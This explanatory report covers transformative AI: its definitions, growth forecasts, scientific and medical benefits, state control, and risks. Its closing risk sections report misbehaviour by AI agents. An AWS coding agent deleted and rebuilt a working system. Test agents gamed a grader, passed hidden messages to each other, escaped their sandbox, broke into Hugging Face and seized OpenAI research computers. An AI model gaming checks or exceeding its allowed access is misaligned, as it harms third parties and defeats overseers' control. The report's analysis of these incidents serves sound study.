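# Transformative AI: its benefits, its risks and how far states can control it

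## What is transformative AI, and what does state control mean?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would change the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. No AI system has yet had an effect on that scale. A few large companies, most of them American, are trying to build systems that could, and they are moving so fast that governments, researchers and some of the companies themselves now ask how much control states will have over the outcome. Researchers study this question in AI governance, a young field that draws on law, economics and political science. The question is part of a much older debate about whether states are losing power to companies and markets.

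### The term and its neighbours

*Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) introduced the definition of transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or larger than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Holden Karnofsky worked for Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, and wanted a term for the developments with the most at stake. He knew this wording left a lot to judgement, so he added a longer version. Under it, AI qualifies if it can fully replace human scientists in developing some other technology that then drives the transition. It also qualifies if it can do, unaided and at roughly the cost of human staff, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or earned more than half of its wages. A surveillance system or an autonomous weapon could qualify too, if it became the main driver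 of such a transition.

Two better-known terms describe what a machine can do. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine that could perform any intellectual task a human can. Superintelligence, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines it, is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain. "Transformative AI" refers to an effect on the world, whatever kind of machine produces it. Karnofsky's example is a system that reads the scientific literature, proposes hypotheses and designs experiments, and so speeds up technology as much as the industrial revolution did, even if it lacks many other human abilities. He expected almost any AGI to be transformative, but a transformative system need not be an AGI. LawAI's *Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review, lists a dozen overlapping names for advanced AI. "Transformative AI" is the most useful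 for a question about governments, because a government has to answer for what happens to its citizens whether or not the machine resembles a human mind.

Karnofsky's definition sets a very high bar. Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, charted six measures of human power and well-being across recorded history and found that the industrial revolution changed them far more than the Black Death or the two world wars. People who speak of a "fourth industrial revolution" usually mean something much smaller. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish three levels, each with a historical parallel: nuclear weapons, which transformed warfare; electricity, which transformed most of daily life; and the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Karnofsky's definition matches the top level. *Forecasting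 Transformative AI* (2019), a survey of experts, uses a test that is easier to check, which is whether AI replaces humans in at least half of economically useful work. However, a weapon that upended relations between states without affecting many jobs would fail this test.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone also argue that every level involves "practically irreversible" change, meaning that no group could reverse it, whatever its will, knowledge and resources. For example, nobody could abolish electricity now without enormous loss of life. If they are right, no government will be able to undo a completed transformation, and "AI lies beyond state control" becomes true almost by definition. The claim is informative only when it is about the steps along the way, such as releasing a particular model, using it in hospitals or schools, or building a data centre.

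### The basic vocabulary

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called parameters, which computers adjust gradually during training on huge amounts of text, images and code. A frontier model is one of the most capable at a given time, and a frontier company is one that trains such models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Compute is the computing power needed to train and run a model, mainly from specialised chips in data centres. Most frontier companies keep their parameters secret and sell access to their models over the internet. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the parameters, so anyone with enough hardware can run and alter it.

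An AI agent is a system that uses software tools and the internet to carry out a task over many steps. When asked about a fault in a program, a chatbot gives advice, while an agent opens the files, changes the code, runs the tests and tries again if they fail. Researchers check such systems with evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves.

The best-known evaluation measure is the time horizon, developed by METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models. METR collects tasks, records how long skilled people need for each, and has the model attempt them all. The time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which the model succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50 or 80 per cent. A model with a two-hour horizon at 50 per cent completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though it may need only minutes for each. The measure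 is less reliable for longer tasks. METR acknowledged in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) that it had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest.

### Where AI stands in late 2026

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new top models within ten days in November 2026, among them Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. But Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates from OpenAI's data that agents reach 80 per cent success only on tasks of about 16 minutes, and that estimates based on benchmarks, the standard sets of test tasks, are 33 times higher. METR judged that AI development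 at Anthropic was running about twice as fast as before. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) gives the range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR credits AI's own help for most of the gain, while Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, two economists cited by Naam, think that higher spending and other inputs seem to explain much of it. Models' judgement lags behind their coding. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports.

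### State control as four abilities

State control means a public authority's ability to learn what is happening, set a rule, enforce it, and undo what has already happened. A state can have any one of these abilities without the others, so it helps to look first at a field where all four are fairly strong.

A company that develops a new medicine in the United States tests it on animals and then, in stages, on people. It gives the results to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which is how the state learns about the drug. Nobody may sell the drug until the FDA accepts that it is safe and, since 1962, that it works. To enforce this rule, the agency inspects factories and can go to court to seize goods, stop sales or prosecute. Doctors, pharmacists and customs officers can each stop an unapproved drug before it reaches a patient. If a danger appears later, the FDA can withdraw its approval,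 and the supply runs out as patients use up the pills.

Even here the fourth ability is limited. The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and some 20 million Americans took it. In 2004 a trial run by Merck, the manufacturer, showed more heart attacks and strokes among long-term users, and Merck took the drug off the market. That protected future patients but did nothing for those who had already had a heart attack. The state also relied on Merck both to produce the decisive evidence and to withdraw the drug. The system works less because officials are experts than because they control whether a drug can be sold, which forces companies to show their data.

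The United States has no equivalent of that hold for AI, and the difference is clearest in what public authorities can learn. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes how four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic measuring how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers found most informative. Anthropic's reason, which may be a good one, was that the details could help competitors. But the FDA sees drug companies' trade secrets and keeps them confidential, whereas no public authority had a right to see the redacted evidence. METR is a private body, and it had access only because Anthropic chose to let it in.

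Hadfield (2026) argues in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* that lawmakers pay too much attention to what the rules should be and too little to the infrastructure that any rule needs. Her examples include registers of frontier models and of AI agents. A register would show an authority which systems exist and who is responsible for them. The authority needs this information to start learning about the systems and enforcing rules, although registration alone does not make them safe.

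How far a government can undo a product's release depends on the product. If it bans a drug, the remaining pills run out. If it bans an open-weight model after publication, people can keep using their copies, and the government has no way to find them all. An order to switch off a model that runs only on its developer's computers could work in an afternoon, although the model may already have written software or taught people things that outlast it.

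### The claim that governments cannot manage alone

In *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit*, published in June 2026 by the American research organisation RAND, Cibralic, Predd and Girven (2026) argue that governments alone are unlikely to manage the risks of transformative AI in time. Their reasons are that private firms do most of the frontier research and deployment, technical progress outpaces the cycles of policy and regulation, and the technology's effects fall largely outside the state's direct control.

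Each reason affects a different ability. If the work happens inside private firms, the state struggles to learn about it. If the technology changes faster than legislators can act, rules arrive late or cover the wrong thing. The technology scholar David Collingridge described this problem in 1980, arguing that a technology is easy to steer only before anyone knows its effects. If those effects are spread across millions of workplaces and homes, an authority has trouble enforcing a rule and even more trouble reversing the effects.

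"Alone" leaves room for governments that act with others, and "in time" allows for the possibility that they might manage eventually. Cibralic and colleagues reviewed literature, interviewed practitioners and ran five tabletop exercises to find out what companies and civil society could contribute. They did not set out to test the claim, and mostly took the weakness of governments as a starting point.

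The British scholar Susan Strange argued in *The Retreat of the State* (1996) that technology and global finance had shifted authority from governments to markets, large firms and other private bodies, and that some of it had passed to nobody. In *Silicon Sovereigns*, Chesterman (2025) applies this argument to AI. He thinks the most important divide may be between public and private power rather than between East and West or North and South, and he compares technology companies with the East India Company, which once had its own army. He also notes the counterargument that some authoritarian governments use AI, or the companies that make it, to strengthen their own control.

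### Three things "beyond state control" can mean

People use the phrase for at least three different situations, and the evidence for one is often no evidence for another.

A state may lack the power to control AI. A law might change little because the developer is abroad, the model is already on thousands of private computers, or no official understands the system well enough to judge it. In Hyperdimensional's *Here's what I think we should do*, the American policy writer Dean Ball argues more broadly that no law or set of laws can control an industrial revolution. He is probably right about an industrial revolution as a whole, but Britain did control parts of the first one. Its Factory Act of 1833, passed decades after the mills had opened, barred children under nine from most textile mills and created inspectors to check compliance. A state that lacks a power may also be able to build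 it. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock expect the necessary institutions to take years to set up, and conclude that governments have to begin before transformative systems exist.

A state may have the power to control AI but not use it. In a paper for the Hoover Institution, Koonin describes how the US administration rescinded safety requirements, moved to override regulation by individual states and kept the testing of frontier models voluntary, an approach he calls a coherent if contested philosophy. Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026), in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, report that comprehensive federal measures against catastrophic risk look unlikely in the next five to ten years. This does not show that such measures would fail. In other cases, it can be hard to tell whether a state lacks the will or the power to act. Chesterman observes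 that most states outside the European Union have hesitated to legislate because they fear losing a competitive advantage. Each could pass a law, but has some reason to think that acting alone would only move the industry elsewhere. The fairest test is probably whether the law would work if the state's main rivals passed it too.

It is also possible that no human institution will have the power. Many fear a loss of control, in which AI systems act against the wishes of the people responsible for them and those people cannot reliably stop them. The usual argument is that AI could improve itself recursively, by speeding up the research that produces better AI, which would then speed up the research again. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted in Mother Jones, expects the systems produced by this loop to be able to overpower human civilisation easily. Many researchers dispute her premises, and most of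 those who share the worry think the extreme risks are a few years away rather than months. The published evidence is not enough to settle the matter, partly because of the redactions at Anthropic. If Cotra is right, handing the frontier companies over to governments would not solve the problem, because officials would be no better able than developers to stop such a system.

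## What benefits could it bring, and how many can be seen today?

The main hopes for AI are faster economic growth, quicker scientific discovery, better medical care and cheaper public services. A government that restricts AI gives up some of these benefits, so their size matters to the question of control. Economists' forecasts range from almost no change in growth to explosive growth. So far, researchers have measured large gains on particular tasks but much smaller gains in what companies and governments deliver.

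### A rule for estimating the gain

Economists usually treat the economy as a list of tasks, such as drafting a contract or laying bricks. They estimate what share of total costs goes to tasks that AI will affect, and how much cheaper AI will make those tasks. Multiplying the two gives the rise in total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. Similarly, if electricity makes up 5 per cent of a bakery's costs and becomes a tenth cheaper, the bakery's total costs fall by 0.5 per cent.

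*The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025), first circulated in 2024, applied this rule to the United States and produced what remains the best-known low estimate. Acemoglu started from research suggesting that AI could do or help with about 20 per cent of the economy's work. He assumed that companies would find it profitable to use AI for 23 per cent of that within ten years, or 4.6 per cent of all tasks. In the experiments then available, AI cut labour costs by about 27 per cent. Since labour is only a little over half the cost of these tasks, the total saving on them is about 14.4 per cent. Multiplying this saving by the share of tasks gives a productivity gain of 0.66 per cent over ten years, or less than 0.07 per cent a year.

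Acemoglu thought even this too high, because the experiments had covered fairly easy tasks. He expects AI, including the extra investment it would attract, to raise GDP by a total of 1.1 to 1.6 per cent over a decade, according to MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*. American GDP has grown by about 3 per cent a year since 1947, so the total gain would equal around half a year of ordinary growth.

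Both of Acemoglu's inputs now look low. The World Bank's *How much will AI affect global growth?* (2026) reports that studies of the United States put the share of tasks between 5 and 15 per cent, and that some find gains of 50 per cent or more on individual tasks. With a share of 15 per cent, Acemoglu's rule gives a gain of 2.2 per cent over ten years. Doubling the saving as well raises this to 4.3 per cent, or roughly 0.4 points a year. The French economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his inputs in 2024 and arrived at about 0.7 points a year, ten times his own estimate.

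*Contra Acemoglu on AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to the rule for a different reason. It argues that Acemoglu counts the gains from doing existing tasks more cheaply but sets aside AI's effect on research. In its example, more fields of science start to advance by using large amounts of computing, which alone could double productivity growth.

Most estimates from 2025 and 2026 are higher than Acemoglu's. Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026), in *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, add up projections for 65 American industries and find the largest gains in knowledge-based services and the smallest in manual work. *AI meets trade* (2026), an OECD paper, also accounts for trade between countries. Conversable Economist's *AI and future growth* (2026) quotes OECD estimates for the G7 group of large rich economies. *Forecasts of AI growth extended*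 (2025) lists forecasts from different institutions, including an early, optimistic one from Goldman Sachs and a more recent one of only 0.15 points from the Penn Wharton group at the University of Pennsylvania. The estimates measure slightly different things, so only large gaps between them are meaningful.

| Estimate | What it measures | Gain, in percentage points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | US total factor productivity | less than 0.07 |
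| Filippucci and colleagues | US total factor productivity | up to 0.9 |
| OECD, quoted by Conversable Economist | G7 output per hour worked | 0.2 to 1.3 |
| *AI meets trade* | Real income per person, OECD and G20 countries | 0.1 to 0.95 |
| Goldman Sachs, in *Forecasts of AI growth extended* | US output per hour worked | 1.5 |

An extra percentage point of productivity growth a year is a lot for slow-growing economies. Output per hour in the G7 rose by only 0.6 per cent a year between 2014 and 2023. But the gain is similar to those from earlier technologies. The World Bank cites estimates that electricity eventually added around 0.9 points a year to productivity growth in Europe and information technology about 0.5. On these figures, AI ranks with electricity, one level below the industrial revolution on Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's scale.

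Historians estimate that British income per person grew by well under 1 per cent a year in the early decades of the industrial revolution. That growth transformed the country because it continued for generations. Most studies of AI assume a single boost spread over about ten years, so they cannot show whether the effect would last.

### Why the rule fails when the changes are large

The rule works for small changes because the share of each task in total spending barely moves. When a task becomes very cheap, its share can change a great deal. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, look at the extreme case, in which machines become infinitely productive at some tasks and the rest stay as they are. Output then rises by a factor of

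(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

where s is the share of spending that went to the automated tasks. The other number, σ, is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is below 1, every task is essential. A car factory with unlimited engines and a fixed supply of brakes can still build only as many cars as it has brakes for. Jones and Tonetti call the tasks that hold back the rest weak links.

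Software accounts for about 2 per cent of American GDP. If σ is 0.5, infinitely productive software would raise GDP by only about 2 per cent. If AI instead did half of all paid work, which accounts for about a third of GDP, the simple rule gives a gain of 33 per cent. The formula gives less than 20 per cent if σ is 0.3, the value that Jones and Tonetti prefer, but 50 per cent if it is 0.5 and 238 per cent if it is 0.75. Economists have estimated σ from past data, but they cannot observe what it would be in an economy full of AI.

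Jones and Tonetti also simulate growth over time, in a model where automation produces new ideas and those ideas produce more automation. If AI continues the pattern of American business since 1950, growth rises from 2 per cent a year to 2.5 per cent by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as computers have, growth passes 6 per cent by 2030 and nears 10 per cent by 2040. Income in the model then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. Infinite income is impossible, so the result is best read as a sign that growth would be faster than the model can describe.

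These simulations depend on a history of automation that nobody recorded at the time, so the two economists asked ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over and when. They call this measurement "heroic". Their main finding is that machines have improved at least 3.6 points a year faster than workers in private business. If ChatGPT's estimate of the rate of automation is twice the true rate, that minimum drops to 0.1 points. The paper is preliminary, and its numbers may change.

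*Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post Bayesian Investor wrote after a talk by Charles Jones, gives the fast scenario as 13 per cent growth by 2040. Bayesian Investor expects at least 30 per cent, because he thinks automation will arrive earlier than Jones will consider.

### When AI also does the research

The highest estimates come from models in which AI speeds up research itself. In the model in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), research in one field makes research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. These two feedback loops speed up growth, while the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas slows it. Growth explodes if the loops together are stronger. In the paper's simulation, full automation of software research and 5 per cent automation elsewhere lead to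 a singularity within six years, meaning that output in the model becomes infinite.

Full automation of software research is a big assumption. METR estimates that AI development at Anthropic runs about twice as fast as before, but people there still direct the work. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* points out that more researchers help only if they can divide up the work. A million AI researchers could not finish a one-year experiment in a minute. The author still thinks a technological explosion is probable, but argues that the usual models overstate what extra researchers can do.

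The forecasts differ depending on whether people remain necessary for some essential tasks. If they do, those tasks limit the rest of the economy, and growth speeds up slowly or not at all. If AI can eventually do everything, including research and building more machines, most models show growth accelerating sharply. Trammell and Korinek (2023) review this full-automation case in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* and find the result robust. Ten-year forecasts such as Acemoglu's leave this case out, so they are poor evidence against it. Models that show explosive growth under full automation are also no evidence that full automation is near.

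Most people with relevant knowledge expect something closer to the first case. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* describes a survey of academic economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, accurate forecasters and members of the public. The median respondent in each group expected American GDP to grow by 2.5 per cent a year, against the 2 per cent typical of official medium-run forecasts. Economists saw a 14 per cent chance of very rapid progress, in which AI surpasses people at many mental and physical tasks. Even in that scenario, respondents expected growth of only 3.5 per cent in 2050, according to the survey team's summary in Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026).

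### What AI has done for science

If the largest gains come through research, the first signs should appear in science. The best-established example is AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the three-dimensional shape of proteins. Working out one shape in a laboratory used to take months or years, and AlphaFold has predicted more than 200 million. Two of its developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

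Claims about newer, general-purpose models are harder to judge. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many include a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step. This is stronger verification than most sciences can offer, although a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the theorem in the manuscript. OpenAI acknowledged that results without such a proof could contain errors. The number of established theorems is therefore unknown and may be smaller than 722. It is also unclear how many of the results other mathematicians will find useful.

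In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system, Reuters reported. Enzymes are proteins that speed up chemical reactions, and some have become valuable tools in medicine. But a research group in Copenhagen, whose account appeared in the *New York Times*, said it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. Both accounts could be true. To measure the benefit, one would need to know how long the group would have taken without Claude, which is not clear from either account.

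Benjamin Jones (2025), an economist at Northwestern University, argues that the gain from AI in a field depends on the share of research tasks it can do, how productive it is at them, and how much the remaining tasks slow the work. Mathematics does well on all three counts, since a proof needs no laboratory and a computer can check it. A new medicine must still go through years of trials in people. AlphaFold saved time early in drug development but did little to shorten the rest.

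### Why faster work produces little extra output

AI has spread furthest in the software industry. MIT Sloan's summary (September 2026) of research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang reports that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 per cent and releases of finished software by 30 per cent, but that downloads did not rise correspondingly.

This can happen because writing code is only part of the work behind a release. A rise of 180 per cent means that programmers write code 2.8 times as fast. If writing code takes 36 per cent of the work, and the other 64 per cent (deciding what to build, reviewing, testing, fixing) takes as long as before, the total time falls to about 77 per cent of what it was. The same team can then make 30 per cent more releases. The 36 per cent is simply the share that fits both figures, and the true share will vary from team to team. Even if writing code took no time,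 this team could make only 56 per cent more releases. Users also have to want the new software, and AI has not given them more time to use it.

The same thing happens in other work. The World Bank cites a study in which customer-support agents in the Philippines became 15 per cent more productive with AI help. Elsewhere, some expert users gained little or became slower. Fewer than a fifth of American firms use AI, and the early adopters may be those with the most to gain. Electricity took decades to raise productivity, because factory owners first had to rebuild their factories around it.

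Companies report a similar pattern. McKinsey, a consultancy, found in *The state of AI in 2026* that 40 per cent of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit was 37 per cent, slightly below the 39 per cent in the 2025 survey. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the survey relies on what managers report and because profits can stay flat while productivity rises if competition forces companies to pass their savings on to customers.

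AI may already be affecting national productivity statistics. According to a lecture abstract from MS2Discovery, a Canadian research institute, software and software research accounted for half of the growth in American output per hour between 2017 and 2024. The abstract takes this as a sign of AI. But most of that period came before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and the calculation also covers ordinary software. It shows that software matters to productivity, which few economists doubt, but not how much AI contributed.

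Economists disagree about how long slow progress in some industries will limit the gains from AI. As AI makes some goods cheaper, people spend more of their income on services it cannot easily provide, such as nursing or childcare, so slow progress in those services has a larger effect on average growth. Economists call this the Baumol effect. Filippucci and colleagues find it small over ten years if workers and capital can move freely between industries. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, expects large gains only after automation has removed the vast majority of weak links, the tasks that limit overall output. He thinks great harm could come sooner, because an attacker with AI has to break only one link.

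### Health and public services

Breast cancer screening provides one of the clearest measurements of AI's benefits in health care. In Sweden, two radiologists normally examine each scan. The MASAI trial randomly assigned about 80,000 women to this method or to one in which AI software rated each scan's risk and sent most scans to a single radiologist. Lång and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Oncology* (2023) that screening detected 244 cancers in the AI-supported group and 203 in the other, with 44 per cent fewer readings by radiologists. False alarms were about as common in both groups.

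Finding more cancers does not prove that more women survive, because some tumours would never have caused harm. The trial is still more informative than most studies of AI, because it measured the service patients received and not only the speed of one step. The software was a specialised image reader, not a frontier model. Its effect on the public also depended on the health service, which could test the software before deciding whether to adopt it.

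Governments hope for similar savings in office work. In late 2024 the British government gave 20,000 civil servants three months' use of Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant for documents, email and meetings. The Government Digital Service reported in 2025 that users estimated they saved an average of 26 minutes a day, about 6 per cent of working time. The Department for Business and Trade evaluated its own pilot with 1,000 licences and found no robust evidence that the time saved made its staff more productive.

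American agencies use AI on a much larger scale. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) cites an official inventory of 3,611 uses, 445 of them classed as high-impact. The inventory contains little information about results, but Caputo gives an example of what agencies could gain. A recent revision of the limit on fine particles in the air changed a single number, yet it took three years, and officials had to process 700,000 public comments and write a 200-page explanation. AI could sort the comments and trace which assumptions the decision rested on. Courts, legislators and citizens could use the same tools to check the agency's reasoning.

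This would help a state learn what is happening and set rules in time, two of the things it must be able to do to control AI. It is less certain whether governments can take advantage of it. Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026) argue in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* that public institutions often lack the skills and infrastructure to use AI well, while private companies adopt it readily, so government tasks shift to companies that are not accountable to voters. Caputo observes that the American government is cutting its expert staff, the people best placed to notice when a system is wrong, just as it adopts AI.

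### Who gets the gains

Access to AI is very unequal between countries. The World Bank reports that low-income countries have less than 0.1 per cent of the world's data-centre capacity and account for less than 1 per cent of ChatGPT use. Only one in four of their people used the internet in 2022. Countries slow to adopt AI can still benefit by importing goods and services that AI has made cheaper elsewhere, according to *AI meets trade*. Poorer countries can also use small models that run on a mobile phone with a weak connection, for example to help a farmer identify a crop disease. These models need much less investment than frontier ones, but somebody still has to train them on local languages and conditions.

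Evidence on how AI affects inequality within rich countries is mixed. Among people doing the same job, AI often helps the least experienced most, which narrows the gap between them and their colleagues. Across the whole workforce, the potential gains seem larger for people with higher incomes, who do more of the work that AI can assist. In the survey's scenario of rapid progress, the richest tenth of Americans would hold 80 per cent of the country's wealth by 2050, the highest share since 1939, and about 10 million fewer people would have jobs.

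History suggests that most of the value of AI will go to consumers rather than to the frontier companies. The economist William Nordhaus estimated that American innovators kept only about 2 per cent of the value of their inventions between 1948 and 2001. Nearly all the rest reached consumers, mainly through lower prices, because competitors could copy or improve on new products. AI could follow the same course while several companies sell similar models and others publish open-weight ones, but this would be less likely if one company pulled far ahead.

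Owners of capital, such as machines, buildings and software, receive about 42 per cent of income in American private business. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, that share eventually falls towards zero if some essential tasks always need people, because the economy is short of workers. If machines can do everything, it rises to 100 per cent. Wages would therefore make up almost none of income in the world with explosive growth, and most people would benefit only if they owned part of the capital or if governments taxed its owners and shared out the proceeds.

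## What dangers does it create, and what has already gone wrong?

AI has improved fastest at working with software, and its most serious accidents so far have come from that skill. In July 2026, during a test, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents broke into another company's computers. Nine days after OpenAI admitted this, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three organisations. The damage was small, but experts disagree about whether these were ordinary security failures or early signs that AI systems could escape human control.

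### Three classes of risk

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts with the backing of some 30 governments, divides the risks of general-purpose AI into three classes. Misuse is deliberate harm, as when a criminal uses AI to break into a bank. Malfunction is unintended harm from an AI system that fails at its task or pursues it in a way its developers did not want. Systemic risks come from the effects of AI on whole societies, such as lost jobs or large-scale persuasion, and can arise even when every system works as designed. Some dangers belong to more than one class. A politician who used AI to seize power would be misusing it and changing a whole political system.

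*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) uses nearly the same classes and also ranks risks by severity. It calls a risk catastrophic if it affects around a tenth of the world's population but people could eventually recover, and existential if humanity could never recover. Most recorded harms are smaller and affect particular people or places. Severity matters because regulators usually learn from disasters, and they could not do so after an existential one. The United States, for example, tightened its drug laws in 1962 after the drug thalidomide caused severe birth defects.

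### Cyberattacks

Misuse becomes more dangerous when AI lets one person do what used to take a team. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, measures this with a simulated company network. An attacker has to complete a chain of 32 steps, from searching the network to controlling all of it. AISI estimates that a skilled person would need about 20 hours.

No model had finished the chain before April 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did so in three of ten attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reported that a newer version had finished it in six of ten. With so few attempts, the difference could be partly luck.

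Small gains in reliability at each step greatly raise the chance of finishing a task this long. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model that succeeded at 96 per cent of steps would finish 27 per cent of its attempts. At 98 per cent it would finish 52 per cent. Real steps differ in difficulty, but the calculation helps explain how models could go from never finishing to finishing often within months.

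The simulation was easier than many real attacks, because nobody was defending the network and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI therefore could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended company, though many organisations are not well defended.

### Finding flaws and fixing them

The same ability helps people protect their systems, because programmers have to find a flaw and understand how an attacker could use it before they can repair it. A security tester working for a bank does much the same work as a thief, but reports the weaknesses to the bank instead of using them to break in.

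In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its AI model Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. International Monetary Fund staff wrote, in an analysis reprinted in DebateUS's *AI Daily*, that the model could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic did not release the model to the public, but gave access to selected companies and organisations that maintain important software so that they could make repairs first.

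Fixing software flaws takes much longer than finding them. Anthropic said at the time that more than 99 per cent of the flaws the model had found remained unfixed. Someone has to confirm each flaw, write a fix and test it, and then every user has to install it. A hospital with old equipment may take months to do so, or never do it. These slow steps are weak links of the kind Charles Jones describes, and an attacker needs only one unpatched flaw.

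IMF staff worry most about flaws in systems that many financial firms share. One attack could hit several banks at once, and extreme losses could cast doubt on their solvency and disrupt markets.

In the long run defenders may benefit more, because a repaired flaw stays repaired and companies can search new software before they sell it. The danger is greatest before the repairs are done, especially if models with this ability become available to everyone. OpenAI expects that to happen soon, including with open models. A government that banned the ability would also lose the quickest way to find flaws in its own systems.

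### Biology

Governments also fear that AI could help someone make a biological weapon. Models answer many difficult biology questions well, but this does not show that a beginner could do the laboratory work with their help.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong and colleagues tested whether AI helps novices with laboratory work. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the AI models of mid-2025. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted laboratory tasks that model the steps of producing a virus. The main measure was completing the core sequence of tasks. Four of the 77 people in the AI group did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 in the other group (6.6 per cent).

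The result is good evidence that mid-2025 models could not quickly turn most beginners into competent virologists, but it is weak evidence against a smaller effect, because so few people in either group succeeded. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. When the researchers combined the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 40 per cent more likely, but the data also fit anything from 25 per cent less likely to 160 per cent more likely.

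The trial provides little evidence about later models, which were already replacing the ones it used when the results appeared. A lack of hands-on skill held back many participants, and it is unclear whether newer models are better at teaching it. The trial also provides little evidence about trained biologists, who may lack only one or two pieces of knowledge and could gain more from AI than beginners do. No one seems to have published a similar laboratory trial using 2026 models.

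### Malfunction before July 2026

*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) reports that a coding agent at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business, caused a 13-hour outage in December 2025. The agent had received a routine repair job, but it deleted and rebuilt a working system. Amazon blamed wrongly set access permissions and said the AI was not at fault. Although the permissions allowed the agent to delete the system, they don't explain why it chose to.

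Bollinger and colleagues distinguish two ways in which people could lose control of AI. An agent could escape from the computers it runs on and acquire resources of its own. Or an agent with a legitimate job inside an institution could gradually go beyond what its operators intended, while they check its work less and less because it is so useful. The second could happen with AI's current abilities. As of June 2026, they knew of no confirmed case of either.

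### The intrusion into Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where much of the AI industry shares models and data. On 8 July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of how well AI can exploit known software flaws. OpenAI left off some of the safeguards it uses in its products so that it could see the agents' full abilities. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access.

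About 1,200 AI agents found a way to leave messages for each other and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that around 700 of them then took part in an attack on Hugging Face. About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

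The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained a limited amount of private data and collected passwords and keys to other internal systems. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July. Over the next six days, agents took full control of a group of OpenAI's own research computers, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI found no effect on its products or its customers' data.

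The incident began when agents tried to improve their test scores. The test designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of ExploitGym's tasks have no valid solution, and agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat. They soon worked out how to produce the correct answers, but concluded that the automated marker would read the record of their actions and reject any answer they had reached improperly. METR found that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the marker worked, while OpenAI gave more weight to the search for solutions as a motive. OpenAI's version of the marker did not check how answers were reached, so the agents could have submitted theirs on the first evening, and the attack did not improve their scores.

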